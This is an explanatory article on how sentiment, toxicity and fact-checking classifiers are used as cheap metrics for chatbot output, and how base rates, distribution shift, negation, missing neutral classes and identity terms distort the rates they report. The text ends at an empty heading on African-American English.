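# Sentiment, toxicity and fact-checking classifiers as cheap metrics, and how they fail on unfamiliar text

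## How a small classifier becomes a metric, and how unfamiliar text distorts it

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example as positive or negative, toxic or harmless, or supported or unsupported by a given source. A classifier metric summarises those labels over many texts, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that the classifier labels as toxic. Companies that operate large language models (the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants) rely on such metrics because their models write far more than anyone can read. A second large model could grade every answer, but the cost would rise with the number of answers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of checking a thousand claims at about nine dollars with a leading large model and about five cents with a specialised classifier.

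Social scientists and market researchers were using classifiers to score tweets for sentiment years before chatbots. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) recounts Gao and Sebastiani's 2016 argument that almost everyone who does this wants to know the share of tweets that express each sentiment, rather than the sentiment of any particular tweet.

A classifier's developers train and test it on a particular collection of text, such as film reviews or comments under newspaper articles. Text that differs from that collection in source, style, length, language, period or topic is called out-of-distribution, and the classifier tends to make more errors on it, or different ones. The reported rate can then rise or fall even when the quality of the outputs has not changed.

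### From a text to a rate

A toxicity classifier takes the text of a chatbot's answer and returns a score between 0 and 1, higher for text that looks more toxic. The team chooses a threshold in advance, say 0.7, and flags any answer that scores above it. They do this for all of the day's answers or a random sample of them. Each answer then counts only as a one if it was flagged or a zero if it wasn't, and the day's reported rate is the number of flags divided by the number of answers scored.

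Some teams skip the threshold and average the scores. *Toxicity*, a page in Amazon Web Services' SageMaker AI documentation, describes one such evaluation. By default, the platform draws 100 random items from a dataset, collects the tested model's responses, scores them with a toxicity detector and reports the mean. In the page's example, a model continues a crime report with a robber's demand for money, and the detector gives the passage a toxicity score of about 0.001. Amazon warns that the scores "may be biased or unreliable" and that the detectors work only in English. A hundred responses is also a very small sample for a rare property. If one response in 200 were toxic, about 60% of such samples would contain no toxic response.

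The monitoring company DataRobot offers similar scores for models in use. Its *LLM metrics reference* lists a sentiment classifier that was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and reached 91.3% accuracy on the same collection. That figure is a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on a chatbot's answers about tax returns. The reference also warns that the toxicity classifier may perform poorly on text that mentions certain identity groups. An October 2023 example run from MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, also loads a ready-made hate-speech classifier and computes toxicity as a built-in metric.

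The classifier in this pipeline can be a word list, an encoder model or a hosted service. A word list is the simplest. VADER, a popular one for sentiment, looks up a score for each word it recognises, adjusts for things like negation and capital letters, and combines the results. An encoder classifier starts as a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that has learned general patterns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further on labelled examples ("fine-tune" it) until it outputs a label and a score. Both of Amazon's detectors are of this type. A hosted service runs the classifier on a vendor's servers, and the user sends text and receives a score. Toxicity researchers have used Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw, more than any other hosted service.

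A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Fact checking mostly relies on entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another; SummaC and MiniCheck are checkers of this kind. The newest type is the decision model, which takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns probabilities over them, without writing any text. TypeSafe AI released one, Jev, in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Jev is the cheap classifier in the price comparison above.

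Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, argue that neither counting a classifier's flags nor adding up its scores yields a good estimate, partly because the classifier may be working on text unlike its training text. Perspective, for example, was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but researchers have applied it to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

The other reason is calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Among texts that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, about 80% have the property. TypeSafe trains Jev to be calibrated, but many classifiers return scores that look like probabilities and aren't calibrated. Wu and Resnick simulated a dataset of 20,000 items, 20% of them positive, and a classifier that separated positives from negatives well. Adding up the raw scores gave an estimate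 of 39.7% positive. After they calibrated the scores against a labelled sample, the estimate was 20.4%.

A threshold removes the need to read scores as probabilities, but it counts a text that scores 0.71 the same as one that scores 0.99, even though the first is less likely to be toxic. If this month's traffic contains more borderline texts than last month's, the same number of flags includes fewer toxic answers.

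### The arithmetic of a reported rate

Prevalence is the true share of texts that have a property, such as toxicity, which nobody knows without examining the texts. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic.

Flags come from two places. Toxic texts make up a fraction of the traffic equal to the prevalence, and the classifier catches a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless texts make up the remainder, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two contributions gives

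reported rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

which is also the expected value that Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, derive for any count of classifier labels.

Suppose 500 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers (0.5%) are toxic. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would flag 400 of the toxic answers and 1,990 of the 99,500 harmless ones. The reported rate would be 2.39%, almost five times the true rate, and the precision would be about 17% (400 out of 2,390).

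Now suppose the chatbot's answers change in some harmless way that the classifier handles slightly worse, so that specificity falls from 98% to 97%. False flags rise to 2,985 and the reported rate to 3.39%. Measured toxicity has risen by more than 40%, even though the chatbot gives no more toxic answers than before.

| True prevalence | Reported rate, specificity 98% | Precision | Reported rate, specificity 97% | Precision |
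|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.39% | 17% | 3.39% | 12% |
| 1% | 2.78% | 29% | 3.77% | 21% |
| 10% | 9.80% | 82% | 10.70% | 75% |
| 50% | 41.00% | 98% | 41.50% | 96% |

Between the rows for 0.5% and 1%, toxicity doubles but the reported rate rises by only 0.39 points. Losing a single point of specificity raises it by about one point. For this classifier, the reported rate equals 2% plus 0.78 times the prevalence, so even a chatbot that never wrote anything toxic would score 2%. If specificity fell by one point while prevalence stayed at 0.5%, the reported rate would be 3.39%. A team still using the old error rates would take that to mean a prevalence of about 1.8%, more than three times the real one.

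The 50% row shows why such a drop can go unnoticed before a classifier goes into use. Many test sets have roughly equal numbers of positive and negative texts. On such a set, losing one point of specificity raises the reported rate by half a point, on a base of 41%, and nearly every flag is still correct.

Scoring more text makes the reported rate more stable but does not remove the error from wrong flags. Kloos and colleagues illustrate this with satellite images of rooftops. A classifier that recognises 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them will count 125 solar roofs in a town of 1,000 houses that has 100. In a city ten times larger, with 1,000 solar roofs, it will count 1,250. With 100,000 chatbot answers, chance variation in the reported rate is about 0.05 points, but the error from wrong flags stays at 1.89 points however much traffic the team adds.

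This problem gets worse as the property gets rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably for events this rare. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 80%, a classifier needs a specificity of about 99.99% for half its flags to be correct.

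Ordinary accuracy, the share of all texts labeled correctly, does not show most of this. The classifier in the chatbot example is 97.9% accurate, but a program that never flags anything would be 99.5% accurate. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 89% for the classifier and 50% for the program.

Balanced accuracy can also hide differences between classifiers, since a high score on one class can make up for a low score on the other. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims, each with a source text, to Jev and to a large general model. Their balanced accuracies were within a point of each other, at 73.3% and 73.8%. Yet Jev approved 23.2% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, while the large model approved only 14.1%. Metrics built on these two systems would therefore give different rates for the same traffic.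 Jev's score also depends on how it is calculated. The 73.3% is an average over 11 datasets, and pooling all the claims raises it to 79.3%. Because a published accuracy figure depends on the mix of texts as well as on the classifier, there is good reason to distrust it as soon as the mix changes.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a change from the text a classifier learned on to the text it now scores. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which is how often each combination of text and correct label occurs. Data are out-of-distribution if this distribution differs between training and use. This broad definition covers cases that affect a metric very differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) separates them by what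 changes and what stays fixed.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, the classifier receives different texts, but the correct label for any given text stays the same. González and colleagues mention a classifier that was tracking opinions of a politician on Twitter when the site doubled its length limit to 280 characters in 2017. A chatbot team creates the same situation whenever a new model version writes longer answers.

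Sensitivity and specificity can both change when the mix of text changes, even if the classifier performs exactly as before on each type of text. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's harmless answers are everyday talk, on which specificity is 98.5%, and 10% discuss violence or prejudice appropriately, on which it is 93.5%. The overall specificity is 98%. If a history course adopts the chatbot and the share of such discussions rises to 30%, the overall specificity falls to 97%. The reported rate then rises from 2.39% to 3.39%, as in the example above, even though neither the classifier nor the chatbot has changed.

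**The prevalence changes.** In prior probability shift, toxic texts become more or less common, but the mix of texts within the toxic and harmless classes stays the same. This would happen if a campaign by hostile users led a chatbot to give more toxic answers of the familiar kind. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, and the reported rate moves in the right direction, but by too little. In the running example, it moves 0.78 points for each point of real change. A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true prevalence.

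The meaning of a flag or a score changes with prevalence. A flag that is right 98% of the time in a balanced test set is right 17% of the time in traffic with a prevalence of 0.5%. Calibration fails for the same reason. González and colleagues point out that a classifier is calibrated only for a given sample, and that in general it cannot be calibrated for two samples whose prevalence differs.

They also measured the error of plain counting under this kind of shift, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. When the share of positive reviews was about the same in training and in use, the count missed the true share by 3.5 points on average. The average error rose to about 17 points when the two shares differed by 50 points, and to over 35 when they differed by 80. Their classifier was a simple statistical model over word frequencies, so the exact sizes may not carry over to an encoder.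 *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a contest in estimating such shares, also states that the count can generally be expected to get worse as the shift grows.

**The label changes its meaning.** In concept shift, the correct label for some texts changes, even if the texts themselves do not. In an example from González and colleagues, a "positive" review used to need more than three stars and now needs more than four, so some positive reviews become negative. For a toxicity metric, the cut-off is set in a policy document. Suppose a company decides that mild swearing no longer counts as toxic, and the true prevalence under the new rule falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. The classifier still applies the rule implicit in its training labels, so the reported rate remains 2.39%.

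That makes concept shift hard to spot on a chart, because the plotted values do not change. It is also the hardest of these changes to correct. In 2023 González and colleagues knew of no estimation method designed to counter it, and they thought the model would need further training on information about the change, possibly new labelled examples.

Real traffic rarely shows only one kind of change. A new model version may write longer answers and also fewer toxic ones. A change in prevalence is manageable if each group of texts still looks the same, but by their account this condition is difficult to verify in practice. A team cannot tell from the reported rate alone which of these changes has occurred.

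### Good filters and good averages

Many teams use one classifier both to block or review individual answers and to report a rate, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) describes a tweet sentiment contest designed on the premise that a good classifier is not necessarily good at estimating rates, and vice versa.

The toxicity classifier from the running example makes a decent filter. If the company withholds every flagged answer, 100 toxic answers remain among 97,610, so the chance that an answer shown to a user is toxic falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 1,000. The filter also withholds 2% of the harmless answers, which a product team might well accept. But if the company uses the share of flagged answers to estimate the toxicity rate, the estimate is almost five times too high.

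Every false alarm and every missed toxic answer matters when a classifier is used as a filter. When it is used to measure a rate, one false alarm cancels one miss, so the error in the count is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. In the example, that is 1,990 minus 100, or 1,890 too many answers counted as toxic. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) works through the opposite case, in which an imperfect classifier gets the count exactly right because it makes as many false alarms as misses.

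Errors in the two directions can cancel out like this in practice. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open language models on labeling tweets, including a set of 500 in which 43.0% were hate speech. These models have about seven billion parameters, far more than a typical encoder classifier, but the same arithmetic applies. One of them, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones, or about 68 tweets in each direction. Its total was therefore correct, even though it would have been a poor tool for removing hateful tweets. Another model, Mistral, labeled 75.2% of the same tweets as hateful.

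The agreement also depends on that particular set of tweets. Kloos and colleagues show that for fixed error rates, plain counting is right on average at just one prevalence, equal to (1 − specificity) divided by (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the toxicity classifier above, this is about 9.1%, compared with 0.5% in its traffic. For Zephyr's error rates it is 43%, which happened to be the prevalence in the test set. If Zephyr were used on a forum where 10% of posts were hateful, and its error rates stayed the same, it would label about 28% of posts hateful.

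## Measuring sentiment: what the score captures and where it errs

Teams run sentiment classifiers over a chatbot's answers to track its tone, or over users' messages to try to learn whether the users are happy. Many have a neutral class besides positive and negative. Encoder classifiers and word lists such as VADER compute their scores in very different ways, so they often fail on different sentences.

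### From words to a score

To build the *VADER* word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms, and had ten paid raters score each one, without context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 terms that had a nonzero average score and on which the raters did not disagree too widely. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

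Five rules adjust these values. Exclamation marks and capital letters make a sentiment stronger, and adverbs such as "extremely" or "marginally" strengthen or weaken it. A "but" shifts weight to the words after it, and a negation reverses the sign. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues) gives the exact numbers for the version in NLTK, a Python library for language processing.

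Take one of the 2014 paper's examples, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible." Only two of its ten words have a value. "Great" comes before "but", so the program halves its 3.1 to 1.55. "Horrible" comes after it, so the program multiplies −2.5 by 1.5 and gets −3.75. The sum is −2.2. A last step squeezes any sum s into the range from −1 to 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

Here that is −2.2 divided by √19.84, or −0.49.

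Whether this counts as negative depends on the cut-off. Hutto and Gilbert treat scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, part of the documentation for the standalone version, puts the limits at −0.5 and 0.5. Under those limits, the complaint about the service is neutral, and so is "The book was good.", which scores 0.44 in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. With different cut-offs, two teams using VADER could report very different shares of positive messages for the same data.

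An encoder classifier learns to score text from training examples instead of using a list of word values and hand-written rules for words like "but". It splits the text into words and pieces of words, represents each as a long list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding words, so "great" ends up with different numbers after "not" than after "really". A final layer turns the result into a probability for each class, and these add up to 1. The encoder can handle phrasings that no rule anticipates, but what it learns depends on its training texts, and nobody can check a score by hand.

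Hutto and Gilbert measured an F1 score of 0.96 for VADER on about 4,200 tweets, while individual human raters scored 0.84. (F1 combines precision with the share of each class that the classifier finds.) A program can beat a person because the reference label was the average of 20 raters, and any single rater strays from the average. These raters also had the same screening and training as the people who scored the word list, which probably helped VADER. Hutto and Gilbert put the usual three-class accuracy of trained classifiers on social media text in the 60% range.

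### Sentences that get the wrong label

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* to test a classifier on one kind of sentence at a time. They used it on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, and on two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews. For most tests, they filled templates with interchangeable words to produce many simple sentences with an obvious correct label. For others, they changed a detail that should not matter in real tweets about airlines and counted how often the prediction changed noticeably.

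The table gives the share of cases that each system failed, in percent.

| Test or example sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is Australian." (neutral) | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
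| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Swapping one place name for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swapping one person's name for another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

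The commercial figures are history by now, but classifiers trained on the same film reviews are still in use, as in DataRobot's sentiment metric.

Negation causes the highest failure rates for the commercial services. VADER also misses some negations because it checks only the three words before a sentiment word. Hutto and Gilbert estimate that this catches nearly 90% of cases. But in their own example, "The food here isn't really all that great", "isn't" comes four words before "great", so NLTK's version of VADER misses the negation and scores the sentence at +0.66.

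When the negation rule applies, it multiplies the word's value by −0.74, whatever the speaker meant. A user complained about this in the GitHub issue *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019). "Not the worst show I've seen" scores 0.51, higher than "The book was good."

A high failure rate on templates does not imply an equally high error rate on real text. About 18% of the film-review sentences used to test BERT and RoBERTa contain a negation, and the two encoders labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly. A classifier can fail on nearly every sentence with a particular construction and still do well overall if that construction is rare. It becomes less reliable as a metric when new text contains more of that construction.

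Sarcasm is harder to write templates for, and CheckList's suggested list of abilities to test omits it. VADER has one special entry for a phrase that is often sarcastic, "yeah right", which it scores as −2. Otherwise it scores sarcastic words as if they were sincere, so the "great" in "Great, it deleted my files again" adds 3.1 points. An encoder could learn that deleted files are bad, but it is unlikely to learn this from film reviews.

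Some words also change polarity with the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot and a serious complaint about a car's steering. Hutto and Gilbert mention "catch", which is negative in a contract and neutral at a fish market. A word list assigns each word a single value. An encoder can use the neighbouring words, but if "unpredictable" appeared mostly in film reviews in its training data, it may well treat the word as praise in a car review.

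#### The missing neutral class

BERT and RoBERTa did so badly on plain factual sentences because their training data had only two labels, positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting any probability of positive sentiment between one third and two thirds as neutral, but this rarely helped. A probability near one half means that the classifier scores positive and negative about equally, but it often gives a confident label to a sentence with no sentiment.

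Errors on neutral messages can dominate a metric when most of the traffic is neutral. Suppose that of 1,000 messages, 200 are positive, 100 negative and 700 neutral. If a two-class classifier gets every positive and negative message right but labels 40% of the neutral ones negative, its reported negative share is 38% instead of 10%. If a harmless change in wording raises that 40% to 50%, the reported share climbs to 45%, even though the true share is still 10%.

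#### Mixed and long text

The correct sentiment label for a review that praises the food and criticises the service depends on what the team wants to know. The CheckList sentences about changed opinions are easier to label, since the present opinion should decide, but the commercial services still got 37% to 42% of them wrong.

VADER also has a problem with length because it adds up values over the whole text. One "good" gives a score of 0.44, and five give 0.93. If a chatbot starts writing five paragraphs instead of one, with a "good" in each, its average score more than doubles even though no sentence has become more positive. The NLTK program also applies the "but" rule to the entire text, so a "but" in the first paragraph of a long answer adds 50% to the weight of every sentiment word after it. The vaderSentiment documentation points to a demonstration that splits longer texts into sentences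 first, which is much safer.

BERT accepts at most 512 words and word pieces, and software commonly cuts off any text beyond that, so the label of a long answer may reflect only its opening.

#### Names, identities and slang

Replacing one place name with another changed Google's prediction in about a fifth of the tweets. Such errors would mostly cancel in an average if they fell evenly in both directions, but they are more dangerous when a team compares countries or groups of users, because each group mentions its own places and names. BERT made systematic errors on identity terms. In simple sentences such as "I am a black woman", it always predicted negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and positive for "Asian" and "straight". The commercial services passed this test, but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that passing does not make them fair.

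Word lists become less accurate as slang changes. VADER did better on tweets than older lists such as LIWC, which classed many opinionated tweets as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert attribute this to the older lists' lack of emoticons, slang and abbreviations. Their own list dates from 2014 and now has the same weakness with newer expressions, since a word without a value counts as zero. The program also ignores a listed word with a hash sign in front of it, so "#BAD" is scored as neutral. An encoder will still label "the update is mid", but if its training text predates the use of "mid" to mean mediocre, the label is close to a guess.

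### From reviews to other kinds of text

The CheckList tests isolate particular errors. To measure the combined effect of such errors, researchers train a classifier on one collection and test it on others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a benchmark called BOSS for this purpose. For sentiment, they fine-tuned T5-large, a language model larger than BERT, on 30,000 Amazon reviews labeled positive, negative or neutral, from 29 product categories, then tested it on seven collections.

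| Test collection | Average length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (as in training) | 55 | 90.9% |
| DSC product reviews, two classes | 130 | 95.6% |
| IMDb film reviews, two classes | 229 | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 132 | 89.3% |
| SST, single sentences from film reviews | 19 | 75.2% |
| SemEval tweets | 20 | 49.9% |
| DynaSent, sentences chosen or written to be hard | 14 | 47.4% |

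The classifier did almost as well on film reviews as on product reviews when the texts were full reviews with a clear verdict. On single sentences from film reviews, some of them neutral, its accuracy was over 17 points lower than on IMDb. It classified only half of tweets correctly, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three classes. Topic seems to have mattered less than length, style and the presence of neutral text, although the comparison does not separate these causes.

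Yuan and colleagues wanted a difficult benchmark and preferred collections that caused large drops in performance, so the results for the hardest sets are not typical of every change of text. The tweets, however, were the only Twitter collection among their candidates, so they were not chosen over an easier Twitter collection.

They also varied model size and the amount of training. Accuracy on the unfamiliar sentiment collections rose along with accuracy on the Amazon reviews, but more slowly, so the gap widened as the classifier improved. A higher published score is therefore a reason to prefer one sentiment classifier over another, but only part of the advantage will carry over to new text. Five methods designed to make classifiers more robust did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

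### Small classifiers against language models

In the same benchmark, fine-tuned small models did better than large language models when there was enough labelled data from the right source, but prompting a large model with a few examples worked better on unfamiliar text. Later work has tested how far these findings hold for sentiment.

*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) compared methods on 32 datasets covering four tasks in eight languages. Only eight of the datasets concern sentiment. Each contains tweets in one language, labelled with three classes and split into about 1,800 for training and 870 for testing. Some methods were "zero-shot", meaning that a language model received instructions but no labelled examples. Others trained a classifier on the labelled tweets, either by fine-tuning a multilingual BERT or by fitting logistic regression, a simple statistical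 model, to the output of another encoder.

| Language | GPT-4, zero-shot | Aya-Expanse 8B, zero-shot | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 68% | 68% | 61% | 45% |
| English | 71% | 71% | 65% | 65% |
| French | 54% | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| German | 67% | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Hindi | 62% | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| Italian | 72% | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| Portuguese | 69% | 69% | 70% | 54% |
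| Spanish | 68% | 69% | 65% | 56% |

Both zero-shot models averaged 66% to 67% across the languages, compared with 62% for logistic regression and 56% for BERT. The trained sentiment classifiers did clearly better than the zero-shot models only in French. On the other three tasks, which involve sorting Bible verses by topic and voice commands by purpose, classifiers with full training data did better than zero-shot models.

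These results favour language models when labelled data are scarce, but 1,800 tweets is a small training set, and the texts were all short. The test tweets were also public, so the language models may have been trained on them. Vajjala and Shimangaud doubt that this mattered much, because zero-shot models did worse than trained classifiers on most tasks. That argument doesn't apply to sentiment, where the language models did better.

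Accuracy varies between languages, and BERT did no better than guessing on Hindi, even after training on Hindi tweets. If such a classifier scored text from a multilingual product, the reported sentiment would shift whenever the mix of languages did. VADER does not avoid this problem. *Experimenting with UD Adaptation of an Unsupervised Rule-based Approach for Sentiment Analysis* (2023) notes that it was mainly an English tool and handles other languages through translation, which adds the translator's errors to its own.

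*Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser, 2025) compared FinBERT, an encoder specialised for finance, with three open language models of seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained all four on growing shares of a mixture of financial news, tweets and other text in English and Chinese. FinBERT's accuracy on news about gold fell by up to 30% as it received more training. The language models did well with little data. Llama 3 reached 92% accuracy on the gold news and 85% on financial tweets when fine-tuned on a tenth of the training set, and 95% and 89% when fine-tuned on all of it.

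Paredes Amorin and colleagues think FinBERT probably declined because it overfitted or lost earlier knowledge while learning from the new data. They also used nearly the same training settings for models of very different sizes. The decline therefore does not prove that a small encoder cannot handle mixed text. Still, a team that retrains an old classifier on a mixture of new texts should test it on each source separately, because the retraining can make it worse.

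### When the text comes from an assistant or its users

Assistants write politely almost regardless of what they have to say, and polite human writing already causes difficulties for sentiment classifiers. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found that negations in unfavourable reviews of scientific papers mostly go with positive words, in phrases like "not convinced", "not clear" and "not satisfactory". Polite criticism is therefore full of positive words, and a classifier scores it correctly only if it handles negation well. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure this would be a great fit", VADER's rule does not connect "not" with "great", so it counts "great" as praise.

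Stock phrases have an even more direct effect. "Great question!" scores 0.66 in VADER, and so does any answer that opens with it and contains no other sentiment words. If 40% of a chatbot's answers are like this and its developers remove the phrase, the average sentiment score falls by about 0.26, although users get the same information.

Reporting bad news accurately also lowers the score. If a user asks a travel assistant about a hotel with terrible reviews, the accurate answer "Guests call the rooms horrible" scores −0.54, while the false answer "Guests call the rooms great" scores +0.62. A team that treats higher sentiment as better quality would prefer the false answer. An encoder would probably rank the two answers in the same order, and correctly, because the first is more negative; the team's mistake is using tone to measure quality.

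Reported opinions, like the one in this example, are another source of error. Much of what assistants write describes other people's views, and the commercial services in the CheckList tests failed on 45% to 68% of sentences where the writer's opinion differed from someone else's. Scoring a question and its answer as one text is also risky. On sentences such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No.", the three services failed 82% to 97% of the time and the two encoders about 55%.

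Validation on text does not establish that users' messages are a better source, even though an unhappy user might be expected to sound unhappy. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018), which used VADER to follow people's emotions through their online posts, points out that earlier tests had checked whether a short text expresses positive or negative sentiment, but not whether the score measures the writer's feelings. Hutto and Gilbert's reference labels came from strangers reading the tweets, so even the F1 score of 0.96 does not show that VADER measures what the writers felt.

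Even an accurate reading of a user's feelings may not show whether the user is satisfied with an assistant. Someone who asks for help with a complaint about a horrible landlord sounds negative before the assistant has replied. Someone who gives up on a useless answer may close the window without typing anything, and a satisfied programmer may only write "now fix line 40". If more people ask the assistant about legal troubles, the average sentiment of user messages will fall even if it helps all of them.

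Comparing the tone of a user's last message with that of the first would remove part of the topic's effect, but it would miss people who leave without comment. A team that wants to use tone as a sign of satisfaction has to check it against a more direct measure, such as users' own ratings or whether they finished their task, and repeat the check when the mix of users or tasks changes.

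## Measuring toxicity: from online comments to the output of language models

Toxicity classifiers, like sentiment classifiers, learn from short texts that people have labelled. Most of these texts are tweets, comments under news articles or messages from Wikipedia discussions, and crowd workers usually label each one without knowing who wrote it or what it replies to. Teams now use these classifiers to score chatbots' answers, which are longer and more polite than comments and often discuss offensive material without endorsing it.

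### What the labels encode

Jigsaw, which will close its Perspective service at the end of 2026, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the instructions for labellers do not match this definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but labellers could mark it as toxic for either reason alone, so a rude joke between friends would count. The paper also questions whether toxic comments generally drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

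Other classifiers measure something slightly different under the same name. Detoxify, the default on the platform that Amazon Web Services describes, was trained on comment datasets that Jigsaw published, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, swearing raises the score whatever the author's tone or intent. The platform's alternative, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, was trained on machine-generated statements, some subtly hateful and some harmless, about 13 minority groups. It focuses on prejudice, so a team that switches between the two detectors can get a different toxicity rate even if both work as intended.

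Individual words are the easiest way to predict the labels. Slurs and insults appear mostly in toxic comments, and words such as "gay" or "Muslim" are also more frequent there, because people who attack a group usually name it. A classifier that gives these words a high weight will label most of its training comments correctly, but it will also mark harmless texts that contain them as toxic. Such texts may be rare in the training data but common elsewhere. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" received a toxic score.

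A high score does not mean a severe case either, and it is a poor guide to how often a flag is right. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 in such a collection are toxic. In traffic where 0.5% of texts are toxic, only about 1.2% of the texts with that score would be toxic, even if the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resembled those in the collection.

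### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) modelled *HateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech, on CheckList. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote short sentences for 29 kinds of hateful and harmless text. They kept 3,728, all with labels confirmed by at least four of five annotators. In December 2020 they tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its general toxicity score, with a threshold of 0.5. They also tested two BERT encoders they had fine-tuned on different collections of tweets.

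The table gives the share of sentences that each classifier labelled correctly, in percent.

| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | hateful | 100.0 | 87.2 | 75.9 |
| Insult by implication | hateful | 85.0 | 71.4 | 61.4 |
| Attack with digits in place of letters | hateful | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
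| Harmless swearing | harmless | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| Praise, such as "I love immigrants" | harmless | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 |
| Slur that members of the group have reclaimed | harmless | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | harmless | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful remark | harmless | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 |
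| Criticism that refers to a hateful remark | harmless | 18.4 | 29.1 | 29.8 |

Perspective recognised 89.5% of the hateful sentences but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was still the best of the four classifiers tested, with 76.6% overall. SiftNinja, a commercial product, recognised only 9.0% of the hateful sentences and no more than half of any one kind. Perspective handled harmless swearing well, so its score does not depend on bad words alone. It failed on sentences that contained the full wording of an attack but reversed or rejected it with a few other words.

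Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless sentences as near-copies of hateful ones, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary traffic. But an assistant produces this kind of text when it explains why a remark is racist. If 1% of a chatbot's answers quote a hateful remark to criticise it, and a classifier flags 84% of them, as Perspective did here, these answers add 0.84 percentage points to the reported toxicity rate. If the remark is in the news and the share of such answers doubles, they add 1.68 points.

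#### African-American English

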